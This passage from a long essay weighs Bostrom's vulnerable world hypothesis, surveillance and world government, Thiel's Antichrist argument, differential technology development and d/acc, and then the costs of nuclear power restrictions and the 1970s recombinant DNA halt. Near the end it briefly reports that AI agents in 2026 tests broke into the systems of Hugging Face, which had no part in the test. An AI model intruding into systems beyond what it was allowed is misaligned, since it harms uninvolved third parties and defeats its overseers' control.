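Bostrom doesn't recommend building the panopticon. He deliberately gave the tag an Orwellian name, and he says he offers "no judgment about the overall balance" of the arguments for and against surveillance and global governance. He considers the hypothesis an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He concludes that the chance of a black ball is one reason to want stronger policing and global governance, that this reason is stronger the more probable the hypothesis is, and that other reasons could outweigh it.

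Bostrom's practical suggestions are much milder, and a government could carry them out without putting cameras in anyone's home. He would start with background checks for staff in some laboratories, better tracking of dangerous materials, and a few closely monitored companies that make DNA to order, so that not every laboratory needs its own machine.

Some passages go much further. Because a dangerous discovery might leave only days to respond, Bostrom considers building the surveillance system in advance and keeping it on standby. He admits that this would be "turnkey totalitarianism" and says that the added risk of tyranny might still be worth accepting. He also notes that, for the purposes of the hypothesis, one superpower able to impose its will on everyone else would be enough. Bayeslord was therefore wrong to read the paper as a recommendation, but right that it contains a serious argument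 for what he feared.

Bostrom turns to policing and governance because he thinks stopping science would be a disaster, and he hopes that with both in place it would be safe to continue. Thiel and others describe him as wanting a world government to stop science, which is nearly the reverse of his view. An accelerationist may still find such policing and governance an absurd sacrifice to make for continued progress.

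### Whether the hypothesis is true

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that destruction is getting easier. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, he writes that many people in technology believe small groups can do more and more damage with guns, germs, poison or hacking, but that he has yet to see a data series showing this trend for any of them. He also worries that extreme cases make bad policy, just as lawyers think they make bad law.

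*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* points out that no statistical analysis of past inventions could settle whether the urn contains a black ball until somebody draws one or the urn is empty. If people had drawn 10,000 balls and none were black, they could conclude with 95% confidence that no more than about 3 in 10,000 are black. At that rate, the next thousand draws would still have a 26% chance of including a black ball. The calculation also assumes that future inventions resemble past ones, but designing viruses may be unlike designing ploughs.

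Researchers can still study a particular technology. They can measure how much it costs to make a stretch of DNA, how much skill it takes, and whether both are falling. That is the kind of evidence Hanson asks for, and if it showed a danger, it would justify controls on DNA synthesis, but not watching everyone all the time. Only surveillance of everything could catch a danger nobody had foreseen, so the case for universal surveillance depends on the general hypothesis, which nobody can test.

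### Totalitarianism as an existential risk

Bostrom's remedies could replace one existential risk with another, permanent tyranny. According to 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, Ord calls such an outcome an "enforced unrecoverable dystopia".

In a chapter he quotes on Econlib (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan estimates a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and then last for a thousand more. His estimate falls to 0.1% if the number of countries doesn't shrink and rises to 25% if it shrinks to one.

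The gap is so wide because of Caplan's theory of how totalitarian regimes end. In *What the Future Holds*, he says a totalitarian state lasts only if each leader hands power to another true believer. But while freer countries exist, the regime has to expose its future leaders to outside influences or fall behind its rivals, and some of those leaders, such as Mikhail Gorbachev, lose faith. A world government would have no rivals. Caplan therefore fears political movement towards world government, and also any technology that helps a regime control who leads it next. Bostrom's two remedies uncomfortably resemble those two dangers, since a ruler with a panopticon could watch his possible successors constantly.

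Caplan's percentages are guesses, and 80,000 Hours thinks 5% is much too high. His figures also include tyrannies that last a thousand years but eventually end. By the reasoning in *Astronomical Waste*, losing a thousand years would be a very small loss compared with extinction, so only tyrannies that never end should count as existential catastrophes, and their probability is lower than 25%. But Bostrom's threshold for devastation is also well below extinction, so accepting even a small chance of permanent tyranny to prevent a disaster from which humanity would recover could make the long-run future worse.

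Bostrom himself warns that a world government captured by a harmful ideology might never allow the experiments that could show people a better way. He suggests designing the surveillance so that several independent bodies must consent before anyone can use it. He also argues that a careful system begun in calm times might prevent a worse one begun in panic. The second argument is better, because governments do build surveillance in a hurry after attacks. The safeguard of independent bodies would work only while they stayed independent, and under a world government there would be no outside power to protect them. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* adds that people who suffered under such a government would have nowhere else to go.

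Governments have abused much weaker powers. In 1963 the US attorney general, Robert Kennedy, approved FBI wiretaps on Martin Luther King. The next year the bureau sent King an anonymous letter that he took as an attempt to make him kill himself. Supporters of surveillance can reply that American institutions did expose this, about a decade later. The example shows why it matters so much who runs the system. In *The Paradox of Turnkey Totalitarianism*, a writer for The Daily Economy imagines a lone gene researcher working on something deadly in his garage and asks who the "we" that stops him would be. *Democratising Risk* similarly criticizes much of the research on existential risk as undemocratic, because it is done on humanity's behalf but reflects values that most people don't share.

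### Peter Thiel's version

Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal and the surveillance company Palantir, thinks fear would bring a world state to power. He set out the idea in four private lectures on the Antichrist in San Francisco in 2025. According to Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025), he described the modern Antichrist as "a Luddite who wants to stop all science" and named Yudkowsky, Bostrom and the climate activist Greta Thunberg as the Antichrist's "legionnaires". Fortune's *Peter Thiel is delivering 4 private sold-out lectures at a club* (2025) reports that he had already told the New York Times that such a figure would take over by talking "about existential risk nonstop".

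Most of the argument does not depend on the theology. Thiel explained it in *Apocalypse Now*, a Hoover Institution interview recorded in October 2024. He had noticed a plot hole in two novels about the Antichrist from the early 1900s, in which a charming leader takes over the world and the novelists never quite explain how. Thiel thinks that nuclear weapons supplied the explanation. People would not normally want a government powerful enough to monitor every keystroke, but they might accept one if they were frightened enough. He said that such a government would have high taxes and no rival to check it, and that its citizens could not move away.

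Thiel also thinks that stopping technology is even more dangerous than continuing to develop it. Like Andreessen, he expects stagnation to turn politics into a fight over fixed resources, and he fears that it would also make governments more authoritarian. *EA as Antichrist*, a reconstruction of his view on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds the premise that AI is the only likely source of much growth in the near future. If that were true, halting AI would probably lead to the stagnation he fears. But the premise is doubtful, and people who reject it could share Thiel's concern about growth and still support a ban on one dangerous kind of AI.

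Thiel gets an important detail of Bostrom's paper wrong. He told the Hoover Institution that Bostrom wants to force people not to have too diverse a set of views. Bostrom does discuss changing people's motives, but he says it would be hard and would offer very partial protection at best.

The Cold War is also hard to reconcile with Thiel's theory that fear of Armageddon leads to a world state. Americans heard in a 1946 film that the choice was "one world or none", and for four decades people in the richest countries lived with the possibility of nuclear war. The number of warheads peaked at 70,000. Yet no world state formed, and the superpowers failed even to disarm. Bostrom uses this history to argue that states may not cooperate in time. It also suggests that they are unlikely to give up their power to a world government merely because people are afraid.

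Fear has done more to expand surveillance within countries than to strengthen international institutions. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress passed the Patriot Act in about six weeks. Thiel himself complains that the law helped make it hard to hide money. Anyone proposing restraint out of fear should therefore worry more about national police powers, which governments can expand quickly, than about the United Nations.

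Many of Thiel's critics attack his motives. In July 2026, after Thiel and Sam Wolfe published a second essay on the Antichrist, Lichtenberg (2026) wrote in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet* that their Antichrist looks just like the people who want to regulate Thiel's companies. Arc Magazine described the 2025 lectures in much the same way, and a USC Dornsife commentary noted that he warns against authoritarian systems while profiting from surveillance tools that could enable them. These criticisms give readers a reason to check his argument carefully, but they can't show that a world state would be safe.

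Lichtenberg's stronger objection is that the theory keeps people from asking whether a particular AI rule is any good, because anyone who wants such rules is supposedly serving the Antichrist. Thiel's argument also uses fear. He says people should worry about both dangers, but far more about the Antichrist, because no one else does. That neglect might be a good reason for him to spend time on the danger, but it isn't evidence of how likely the danger is.

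### Speeding up defence

Bostrom had proposed a gentler approach in 2002 called differential technological development, which means slowing down technologies that increase existential risk and speeding up those that protect against it. It works even if every possible technology will arrive eventually, because the order still matters. For example, a vaccine can save more people if it arrives a year before an engineered virus than if it arrives a year after.

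Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues developed this into a principle for governments and research funders in *Differential Technology Development* (2022). They distinguish three kinds of technology that reduce risk. Safety technologies make a dangerous technology less dangerous, as a better containment system does for a reactor. Defensive technologies limit the harm without changing the dangerous technology itself, as vaccines do. Substitutes provide similar benefits with less danger, as solar panels can when they replace coal. A funder can support all three without prohibiting anything.

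Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, went further in this direction with d/acc, introduced in his November 2023 essay *My Techno-Optimism*. The *d* stands for defence, and also for decentralisation, democracy and differential. He agrees with accelerationists that most technology is very good and that delay does great harm, but he worries that AI could cause a catastrophe and that a small group could use it to control everyone else. So he wants people to build things that make attacks harder without putting anyone in charge, such as secure software, better ways to check information, clean indoor air, and local sources of food and energy. His historical model is Switzerland, where mountains made conquest difficult and helped people govern themselves.

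The two proposals differ on restraint. Half of Bostrom's principle is about slowing some technologies down, which requires somebody to decide which ones. Buterin mostly drops that half. This makes d/acc far easier for an accelerationist to accept, but the dangerous technology may then arrive as soon as it would have anyway, and the defence has to be ready by that time.

### An engineered virus

Suppose somebody releases a virus that spreads through the air, and each infected person infects three others. The outbreak will shrink if that number falls below one. Say that 80% of infections happen in shared indoor spaces, and that filters and germ-killing ultraviolet lamps prevent 80% of those. Each case then leads to

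3 × (1 − 0.8 × 0.8) ≈ 1.08

further cases. That is still slightly too many, but masks for people with a cough might be enough to end the outbreak.

If each round of infection takes five days, there are 20 rounds in a hundred days. In this simple model, 100 initial cases would spread through most of the world's population if nothing slowed them down. With the filters, there would be fewer than 500 new cases in the twentieth round.

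Vaccines alone would come too late. Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine within days of Chinese scientists publishing the virus's genome in January 2020, but regulators did not authorise the first vaccines in Europe and America until that December. Air filters installed beforehand would give vaccine developers time, and they work on viruses nobody has identified yet. A commenter in the Effective Altruism Forum's discussion of *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* made the general point against Bostrom that mass surveillance is just one possible answer to an engineered pandemic, and that very good vaccines or protective equipment could be another.

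Clean indoor air also has political advantages. A government might have to require it in building codes, but inspectors would check the ventilation without monitoring the tenants, and voters could repeal the rule. The argument for it hardly depends on fear, because people would catch fewer colds every winter even if nobody ever released a dangerous virus.

But the defence has limits. If each case infected 15 people, as with measles, the same equipment would still leave each case infecting more than five, and a perfect vaccine alone would have to reach 93% of people to stop the spread. An attacker could also choose a disease that spreads by water or insects, or one that attacks crops. Bostrom includes air filters in his own list of useful measures, but warns that they protect against only some of the possible dangers.

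### When attack is cheaper

Defence can work even though attacking is often cheaper. Suppose an attack costs $1 million, and filtering the air in the world's shared buildings costs $100 billion a year. The defenders spend 100,000 times as much as the attacker, but only about 0.1% of world output. The filters also work as well against the tenth attack as the first. The feasibility of a defence depends on whether the defenders can afford all of it, and whether each new attack forces them to buy it again.

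Defenders against missiles must keep adding to their defenses, because every extra missile requires at least one more interceptor. In the "easy nukes" scenario, no defense exists. Bostrom accepts that differential development can't solve problems where destruction keeps its advantage even once technology is fully mature. If the materials for such a weapon are rare, limits enforced by inspections can make up for the lack of a defense, but if they are everywhere, the choice is between very intrusive policing and accepting the danger. Defensive technology is valuable because it makes that situation less common, but nobody can promise that it will never arise.

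Buterin came to a similar view about AI. In *d/acc: One Year Later*, published in January 2025, he proposed making people legally liable for harm from the AI they use, deploy or develop. In case liability wasn't enough, he described a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two. Large AI chips would stop running unless three international bodies signed a permission every week, and the signatures would apply to all chips or none, so the bodies could not favour one company. This restriction needs a central authority, but a much narrower one than Bostrom's, because it would control industrial hardware and would not need cameras in people's homes.

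### Telling the two kinds apart

All of this assumes that people can recognise a protective technology before they build it. They can't in Bostrom's original urn, where the colour of every ball is a surprise. He therefore gives the balls textures as well, which are a clue to their colour. He thinks it is obvious, for example, that people shouldn't work on biological weapons and should work on detecting outbreaks.

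Many cases are harder to classify. Submarines carrying nuclear missiles are among the most destructive machines ever built, but they made the Cold War safer because neither side could destroy the other's submarines in a surprise attack. Better ways of finding submarines sound defensive, but they could have made a first strike tempting. Whether a technology protects people depends on how it changes everyone's incentives, and engineers may not be the best judges of that. In AI, researchers developed training from human feedback partly to make systems safer, but it also helped turn language models into popular products, which drew more money into the AI race.

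Funders can tolerate some mistakes of this kind, because a foundation that supports the wrong project can stop the next year, and other foundations may have chosen differently. A legal ban based on the same mistake would be harder to undo and would bind people who disagreed with it. So it makes sense to demand much better evidence before slowing a technology by law than before speeding one up with a grant, unless the grant could itself produce something irreversible.

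People can sometimes separate a technology's dangerous uses from its useful ones. Vaccine researchers need made-to-order DNA, and so would someone building a virus. A company that makes DNA can check each order against a list of dangerous sequences and ask who the customer is. This screening works while a limited number of companies make most of the DNA. If cheap machines let every laboratory make its own, manufacturers would have to build the checks into the machines, and regulators would have to stop people from removing them.

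## Nuclear power as the example of costly fear

Nuclear power gives accelerationists one strong historical example of restraint that killed people. They argue that frightened voters and cautious regulators held it back, utilities burned coal instead, and the smoke killed far more people than reactors ever have. Andreessen calls this perhaps the most catastrophic mistake of his lifetime, and the conservative radio host Erick Erickson cites the 100 nuclear plants America never built as a warning against AI safety campaigners. They are right about coal's death toll, but it is much less clear that fear was the main reason nuclear power stalled, or that the lesson applies to technologies that could end humanity.

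### Deaths per unit of electricity

Researchers compare energy sources by deaths per terawatt-hour (TWh), roughly the electricity that 150,000 people in the European Union use in a year. According to Our World in Data's *Nuclear Energy* (2020), coal causes about 25 deaths per TWh, oil 18, gas 3 and nuclear power 0.03. A town of 150,000 would therefore have about 25 early deaths a year if it ran on coal, and one every 33 years if it ran on nuclear power.

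The coal figure is a 2007 estimate of deaths from air pollution caused by European power plants. It is probably too low as a world average, because European plants are cleaner than most and later research found air pollution more harmful than was thought in 2007. Our World in Data suggests the true world average could be between 93 and 224 deaths per terawatt-hour.

For nuclear power, the figure is mostly a count of accident deaths divided by the electricity that reactors have produced. It assumes 433 deaths from Chernobyl and 2,314 from Fukushima. Most of the Chernobyl deaths are themselves an estimate. UN scientists attributed to radiation about a quarter of the 19,233 thyroid cancers found in people who were under 18 at the time, and up to 8% of those patients, or 385 people, may die of the disease. Other researchers have estimated as many as 60,000 deaths by assuming that even tiny doses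 of radiation cause some cancers across a large population. Nuclear power stays far ahead of coal whichever estimate is right:

| Deaths assumed from Chernobyl | Nuclear deaths per TWh | Coal deaths for each nuclear death |
|---|---|---|
| 433 | 0.03 | about 800 |
| 4,000 | 0.07 | about 360 |
| 60,000 | 0.68 | about 37 |

An average of past deaths leaves out accidents that haven't happened yet, and one accident can change it a lot. The 1975 collapse of the Banqiao dam in China killed about 171,000 people and raised hydropower's death rate from 0.04 to 1.3 deaths per terawatt-hour. But a nuclear accident as deadly as Banqiao would raise nuclear power's rate to only about 1.9, which is still lower than the rate for gas.

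Nearly all the Fukushima deaths came from the evacuation. More than 150,000 people had to leave their homes. *Implications of the evacuation of hospitalized patients in a nuclear emergency* reports that over 50 hospital patients died during or soon after the evacuation because it interrupted their care. They had not been exposed to excessive radiation. Precaution therefore caused many of the deaths attributed to nuclear power.

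### Japan after Fukushima

Within 14 months of the Fukushima accident in March 2011, every reactor in Japan had stopped. Utilities replaced the lost power by burning imported fossil fuels, and electricity became more expensive. In *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019) asked whether people died because they could no longer afford to heat their homes.

They used monthly data from Japan's 21 largest cities between 2007 and 2014. Electricity prices rose by 38% in the Tokyo region, which had relied heavily on reactors, but by 14% in Okinawa, which had none. Because the government controlled household prices, the differences reflected the cost of supply rather than changes in demand. The economists found that a 10% price rise cut electricity use by about 3%, and that freezing weather killed more people when electricity was more expensive. Prices made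 no difference to deaths in mild weather, as one would expect if the harm came from unheated homes.

They estimated 1,280 extra deaths over four years in cities that held 28% of the population. If people elsewhere responded in the same way, the national total would be over 4,500. They compared this with 1,232 deaths from the evacuation and a projected 130 from radiation, and concluded that the shutdown had probably killed more people than the accident.

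The paper appeared in a journal two years later as *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production* (2021). Its abstract still reported deaths from cold but no longer made that comparison. The comparison was doubtful anyway, because a shutdown could lower the chance of another accident but could not save people already killed by the first. If the 4,500 figure is right, closing the reactors would have had to prevent about two more accidents as deadly as Fukushima in four years to prevent as many deaths as it caused. That seems very unlikely, though a halt of a few months to check the other plants for the same weakness would have been much easier to defend.

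Some of the harm also came from the government's campaigns urging people to save electricity during the shortage. He and Tanaka (2023), in *Energy Saving May Kill*, found that these campaigns raised deaths, particularly on extremely hot days, mainly because people used less air conditioning.

### Germany's phase-out

Germany had 17 reactors in 2011, which supplied about a quarter of its electricity. After Fukushima, Angela Merkel's government closed roughly half of that capacity at once and decided to close the rest by 2022. Jarvis, Deschênes and Jha (2022), in *The private and external costs of Germany’s nuclear phase-out*, estimated what would have happened if the reactors had kept running. They trained a machine-learning model on hourly data to predict each plant's output from demand, fuel prices and the supply of renewable power, then reran it as if the closed reactors were still operating.

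Coal plants and imports filled most of the gap. *The Unintended Consequences*, an infographic for engineers by Winters, gives the 2017 results from an earlier version of the study. Germany produced 53 TWh less nuclear power that year than it would have without the phase-out, and coal supplied about 35 TWh of the difference. Air pollution from power plants killed about 8,500 people, compared with 7,400 had there been no phase-out. The total cost to society was $12 billion a year in the earlier version and between €3 billion and €8 billion in the published one, mostly from deaths in both.

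A rough calculation suggests that the safety benefits would not make up for this. The world's reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years, with two accidents of the highest severity. At that rate, the ten reactors Germany had closed by the end of 2017 would have had one such accident every thousand years on average. Even if each accident killed 60,000 people, closing the reactors would save an average of 60 lives a year, compared with about 1,100 lost to pollution. Two accidents are too few to give a reliable rate, but the conclusion would hold even if the true rate were ten times higher.

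Mark Delucchi, a Berkeley researcher, told Grist in *The cost of Germany going off nuclear power* that the study answered a fairly obvious question, since everyone already knew that coal was worse. He thought the more important question was how much nuclear power the world should have in the long run. Another problem is that the earlier model gave Germany the same amount of renewable power with or without the phase-out. If closing reactors made the country build wind and solar farms faster, the model overstated the cost. Deschenes (2022) reports in *Out of phase* that coal and imports still filled most of the gap after the researchers allowed for faster investment in renewables.

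The damage to the climate may have been temporary. Loiacono, Rizzo and Secomandi (2025), in *Nuclear phase-out can we catch up on CO2 emissions?*, compared Germany with a weighted mix of other countries chosen to resemble it. After the phase-out began, Germany's emissions from fossil fuels fell more slowly than those of the comparison group, but the gap had closed by 2023 as renewables grew. The pro-nuclear campaign group WePlanet (2026) estimates that 24,000 people died in the meantime. Its estimate is that high partly because it assumes that coal replaced almost all the lost power until 2023, whereas in the economists' model for 2017, coal replaced about two-thirds.

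### How fear misleads

In *Perception of Risk* (1987), the psychologist Paul Slovic reported that college students and members of the League of Women Voters ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while experts ranked it twentieth. Slovic found that people demand strict regulation of whatever scores high on "dread risk", meaning dangers that seem uncontrollable, that people don't choose, and that could kill many at once or harm future generations. Radiation has all these features, unlike coal smoke, which has few.

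In related surveys, the non-experts gave nuclear power some of the lowest estimates of deaths in an ordinary year, but they rated it as very risky because they thought a bad year could be a disaster. That worry was reasonable in the 1970s, and decades of operation have since provided much better evidence about how bad an accident can be.

People also judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, a habit the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman called the availability heuristic. Chernobyl is widely known, while few people could name someone killed by a particular coal plant. But living near a disaster doesn't always make people more fearful. According to a Kennan Institute blog, Ukraine got more than half its electricity from nuclear power decades after Chernobyl.

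Strong emotions can also make people ignore probability. In an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee, the typical person would pay $7 to avoid a 1% chance of an electric shock and only $10 to avoid a 99% chance. To avoid the same chances of losing $20, the typical person would pay $1 and $18, which is much closer to what the odds justify. Someone who treats a reactor accident like the shock will want nearly the same precautions whether the chance is one in a hundred or one in a million.

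The same research gives no general reason to think that fears of extinction are exaggerated. Yudkowsky argued in a 2008 essay on cognitive biases that people may underestimate such dangers because nobody can remember one. Films about killer robots have the opposite effect, since they make one kind of AI disaster very easy to imagine.

### Sunstein on precaution

Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, used this psychology in *Laws of Fear* (2005) to criticise strong versions of the precautionary principle. He argues that, taken literally, they forbid every option. Nobody can prove that a new reactor is safe, so the principle forbids building it. Smoke from burning coal instead will kill people, so the principle forbids that too. Going without the electricity could leave people freezing at home, so it is also forbidden. People think the principle gives an answer because they notice only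 one of the dangers, usually the most vivid.

Sunstein accepts the weak version of the precautionary principle, and his criticism doesn't automatically favor innovators, who also have to compare the risks on each side. He proposes a narrower principle for potential catastrophes. If experts can estimate the probabilities, governments should weigh the full expected loss and pay for some margin of safety. If nobody can, it may be reasonable to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, a rule called maximin. Governments should still look for cheap precautions and count the new risks that precautions create. Sunstein also thinks it can be worth paying to avoid irreversible harm, because that keeps options open while people learn more.

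This comes close to the effective altruists' argument. If building superintelligence could end humanity and waiting two years could not, maximin favours waiting. It gives much less support to a permanent worldwide ban, whose worst outcome might be a tyranny that never ends. Maximin also ignores how likely the worst outcome is, so an opponent could defeat almost any proposal by imagining a terrible enough result. It makes sense only for dangers supported by some evidence, and people disagree about whether extinction by AI is such a danger.

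### Fear, cost and cheap gas

In the preliminary paper *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024) found that growth in the number of reactors fell immediately and permanently after Chernobyl, mainly in democracies. They estimate that air pollution resulting from this slowdown has caused the loss of 318 million years of life, though they warn readers not to take the number literally.

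People who gained from the fear of nuclear power reinforced it. In the United States, fossil fuel companies increased their campaign donations after Chernobyl, and politicians who received more of this money voted against nuclear power more often. British members of parliament sponsored by miners' unions became much more likely to speak against it. The study also found that democracies kept old reactors running past their planned retirement because they built so few new ones, and that these older plants had more accidents.

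American utilities stopped ordering reactors in 1978, a year before the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania and eight years before Chernobyl. They had already cancelled dozens of orders. After the oil shock of 1973, demand for electricity grew much more slowly than they had planned, and high interest rates made it expensive to borrow for ten-year projects. Much later, when some companies tried again, demand was flat and fracking had made gas cheap. Gas plants were also quicker to build, taking about two years. Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power* (2016) describes the accident as just one factor in the industry's troubles.

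Fear of nuclear power is hard to separate from its cost, because public opposition can make reactors more expensive. *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (2020) reports that American states with more environmentalist politics had higher construction costs for nuclear plants but not for coal plants. High local wages would probably have raised the cost of both, so politics is a plausible explanation. Makarin and colleagues add that regulators often changed their requirements while a plant was under construction.

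Other costs are harder to blame on fear. The estimated cost of two reactors in Georgia rose from $14 billion to $23 billion, and later to more than $30 billion, despite federal financial support. The builders had little recent practice and started before finishing the detailed design. The evidence for lobbying also has another possible explanation. An earlier version of the Chernobyl study, *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment*, found a bigger slowdown in democracies with large fossil fuel reserves. Those countries have stronger fossil fuel lobbies, but their cheaper fuel could also explain the slowdown.

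Nobody has shown how much of the decline each cause explains. Fear probably explains most of the closures in Germany and Japan, where companies had already built and paid for the reactors. It explains less of America's failure to build new ones.

### Who decided

Voters had far more say over nuclear power than the charge of elitism suggests. Austrians rejected their first nuclear plant in a 1978 referendum, when it was already built. Swedes voted for a phase-out in 1980, and Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987 and again in 2011. Germany's parliament approved its phase-out, and almost the only opponents were politicians who wanted it to go faster. A 2015 survey found that 81% of Germans supported the phase-out.

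Regulators and campaigners made many of the smaller decisions, and their rules could make a reactor unaffordable without anyone voting for a ban. Lobbyists mattered too, although Marginal Revolution's *The Unseen Fallout* (2024), which opposes the slowdown, says of their role that "that is just how democracy works". A democratic decision can still kill people, and many of those who breathe the smoke live across a border from the voters who made the decision.

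Several countries later reversed their decisions to restrict nuclear power. Sweden's parliament, for example, voted in 2010 to allow new reactors on existing sites. But repealing a restriction doesn't rebuild demolished plants or replace retired workers, so the delay it caused can continue after the repeal.

Enforcing limits on nuclear power required very little control over ordinary people, because a reactor is too big to run in a garage and needs a licence and a grid connection. The sharpest slowdown happened in democracies, which counts against the claim that restraint always requires authoritarian government.

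### Whether the lesson carries over to extinction

Reactor accidents are terrible, but their damage is limited. Chernobyl contaminated a large area, but the rest of the world could still study what had gone wrong. Engineers then upgraded the other reactors of the same design, and international inspectors strengthened their safety rules. People know that nuclear power is safer than coal because researchers have counted the deaths over decades of reactor operation, including those from accidents.

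The effective altruists' argument concerns technologies that might not allow this. Suppose a technology has a 1% chance of killing everyone each year. It would have a 90% chance of causing no deaths in its first ten years, and its record would then look safer than that of solar panels. Its expected toll would still be 80 million deaths a year. Although a good safety record is strong evidence about frequent, limited accidents, it is weak evidence about a rare one that nobody survives.

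Accelerationists can reply that AI's dangers are also bounded. Two writers in the Breakthrough Journal, who have spent much of their careers on disputes about nuclear power and climate change, call those dangers "Catastrophic, Not Existential". They expect AI to worsen familiar threats such as hacking and biological weapons, and they compare the alarming incidents of 2026 to test flights, in which engineers push an aircraft to its limits to learn how it fails. If they are right, the nuclear example applies quite well, and restrictions on AI should be judged as a reactor closure is, by comparing the deaths they prevent with the deaths they cause. But testing of this kind is a good way to learn only if failures stay contained, and in one of those tests AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that had no part in the test.

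Effective altruists don't have to defend the campaign against nuclear power, and some have opposed that campaign. Founders Pledge, a charity that shares the movement's approach to giving, has recommended donations to Clean Air Task Force, which promotes advanced reactors among other technologies, and to TerraPraxis, which wants to put reactors on the sites of old coal plants. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord gives nuclear war about a one in a thousand chance of causing an existential catastrophe within a century, and he doesn't list reactor accidents in his table of risks. A fair objection to relying on deaths per TWh is that a country that can enrich uranium for its reactors is closer to being able to build a bomb.

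The nuclear example is most damaging to advocates of restraint who promise that a limit will be temporary. American regulators added safety rules for years, often without comparing nuclear power to the coal that people would burn instead, and were slow to loosen them as evidence about reactors improved. The rules on recombinant DNA research, by contrast, became less strict within a few years.

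## Two voluntary halts in biology, recombinant DNA and mirror life

Recombinant DNA combines pieces of DNA from different organisms. Limits on research into it began in 1974, when some of the leading experts asked colleagues around the world to stop certain experiments. Fifty years later, another group of biologists asked everyone never to create mirror life, meaning organisms built from mirror-image molecules. Like the 1974 group, they had no power to enforce their request.

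### The 1974 letter and Asilomar

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning to join bacterial DNA to the genes of SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. He then planned to put the combined DNA into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, telephoned Berg to object that the bacteria might carry cancer genes into people. Berg consulted other scientists and postponed putting the DNA into *E. coli*.

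Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, describes how this private worry became a public one. He ran the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, for much of the dispute. By 1973 biologists had an enzyme that made it easy to splice DNA from almost any source. At a conference that June, biologists voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to look into the dangers, and the academy asked Berg for help. In July 1974 he and a few colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment until they understood the hazards or could contain them. One kind would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make new toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause tumours, to DNA that could copy itself in bacteria.

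The signatories had competitive reasons to continue their research. In 1971 Andrew Lewis, a young NIH virologist, was reluctant to share some hybrid viruses with anyone who wouldn't agree to take precautions. James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA, came up to him at a meeting and listed ways to make him hand over the viruses. Three years later Watson signed Berg's letter, though he later regretted it because he decided the dangers were imaginary.

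About 150 molecular biologists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. They agreed to resume most of the work, with stronger precautions for experiments that seemed more dangerous. In June 1976 the NIH issued guidelines along these lines, with four levels of laboratory containment from P1, the lowest, to P4. For the riskier experiments, the guidelines also required weakened bacteria that would rarely survive outside a laboratory.

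The NIH relaxed the guidelines in 1978, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed little or no special approval. Researchers had tested some of the fears directly. For example, NIH scientists put DNA from a mouse tumour virus into *E. coli*, gave the bacteria to mice, and found the bacteria far less infectious than the virus. Years of ordinary experiments without a disaster were further evidence. The NIH could loosen the restrictions because scientists could learn from small, contained experiments whether larger ones were safe.

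### What the delay cost

The halt lasted about seven months and covered only some experiments, so it probably did little direct harm. Regulators approved the first medicine made with recombinant bacteria, human insulin, in 1982. Diabetics already had insulin from pigs and cows, so a delay of a few months would have killed few of them. Growth hormone is more worrying because until 1985 doctors gave children hormone from corpses, and some later died of a brain disease it had transmitted. If the halt delayed the recombinant version even slightly, it may have led to more of these deaths.

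The guidelines probably caused more delay than the halt did. In 1978 Walter Gilbert's team from Harvard had to fly to a high-security laboratory in England to work on the human insulin gene. The experiment failed, and the Californian company Genentech and its partners succeeded first. They used a gene they had built from chemicals, so they didn't need such a laboratory.

The halt also hurt scientists politically. Fredrickson writes that by restricting themselves they risked the freedom their work depended on, and that about five years of angry argument followed. Members of Congress introduced 16 bills to regulate the research, though none became law. Scientists who expect such a reaction might withhold future warnings.

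### Experts deciding for everyone

Berg chose the final list of invitees to Asilomar, all of them from the elite of molecular biology. About 90 were American and 60 came from 12 other countries. The organisers also invited 16 journalists, who had to promise to publish nothing until the meeting ended. On the opening morning, the biologist David Baltimore told the audience that if they couldn't reach a consensus, there was nobody else to turn to. Senator Edward Kennedy objected later that year that scientists alone had imposed and lifted the moratorium.

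The guest list affected what people discussed as well as who could vote. Molecular biologists knew most about laboratory accidents and concentrated on containment. George Church, a Harvard geneticist who worked in the field from its early days, told The Harvard Crimson for *Testing ‘God’s Law’* that the public debate made the same mistake by focusing almost entirely on accidental release and ignoring bioterrorism. He thinks the danger was "overblown and under blown at the same time".

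Some of this is hard to avoid. In 1974 few people outside molecular biology knew the technique existed, and a public inquiry might have taken longer than the halt. But scientists wanted to do the experiments, which gave them a reason to judge the work safe. Critics of Asilomar could therefore worry that it had been too permissive, whereas accelerationists today usually worry that experts will be too cautious.

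### The Cambridge review board

The argument reached voters in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard was planning a P3 laboratory. The city council held its first hearing on June 23, 1976, the day the NIH released its guidelines. According to Time's *DOOMSDAY*, Mayor Alfred Vellucci warned that something "such as a Frankenstein" might crawl out of the laboratory. One residents' committee wrote that death from a nuclear accident would at least be quick, while death from DNA research might be "lingering and painful".

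In July the council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on P3 and P4 experiments, as Science for the People's *Current Opinion* reported. Harvard and MIT agreed to it. The council also asked for a board to review the research, and the city manager, James Sullivan, had to choose its members.

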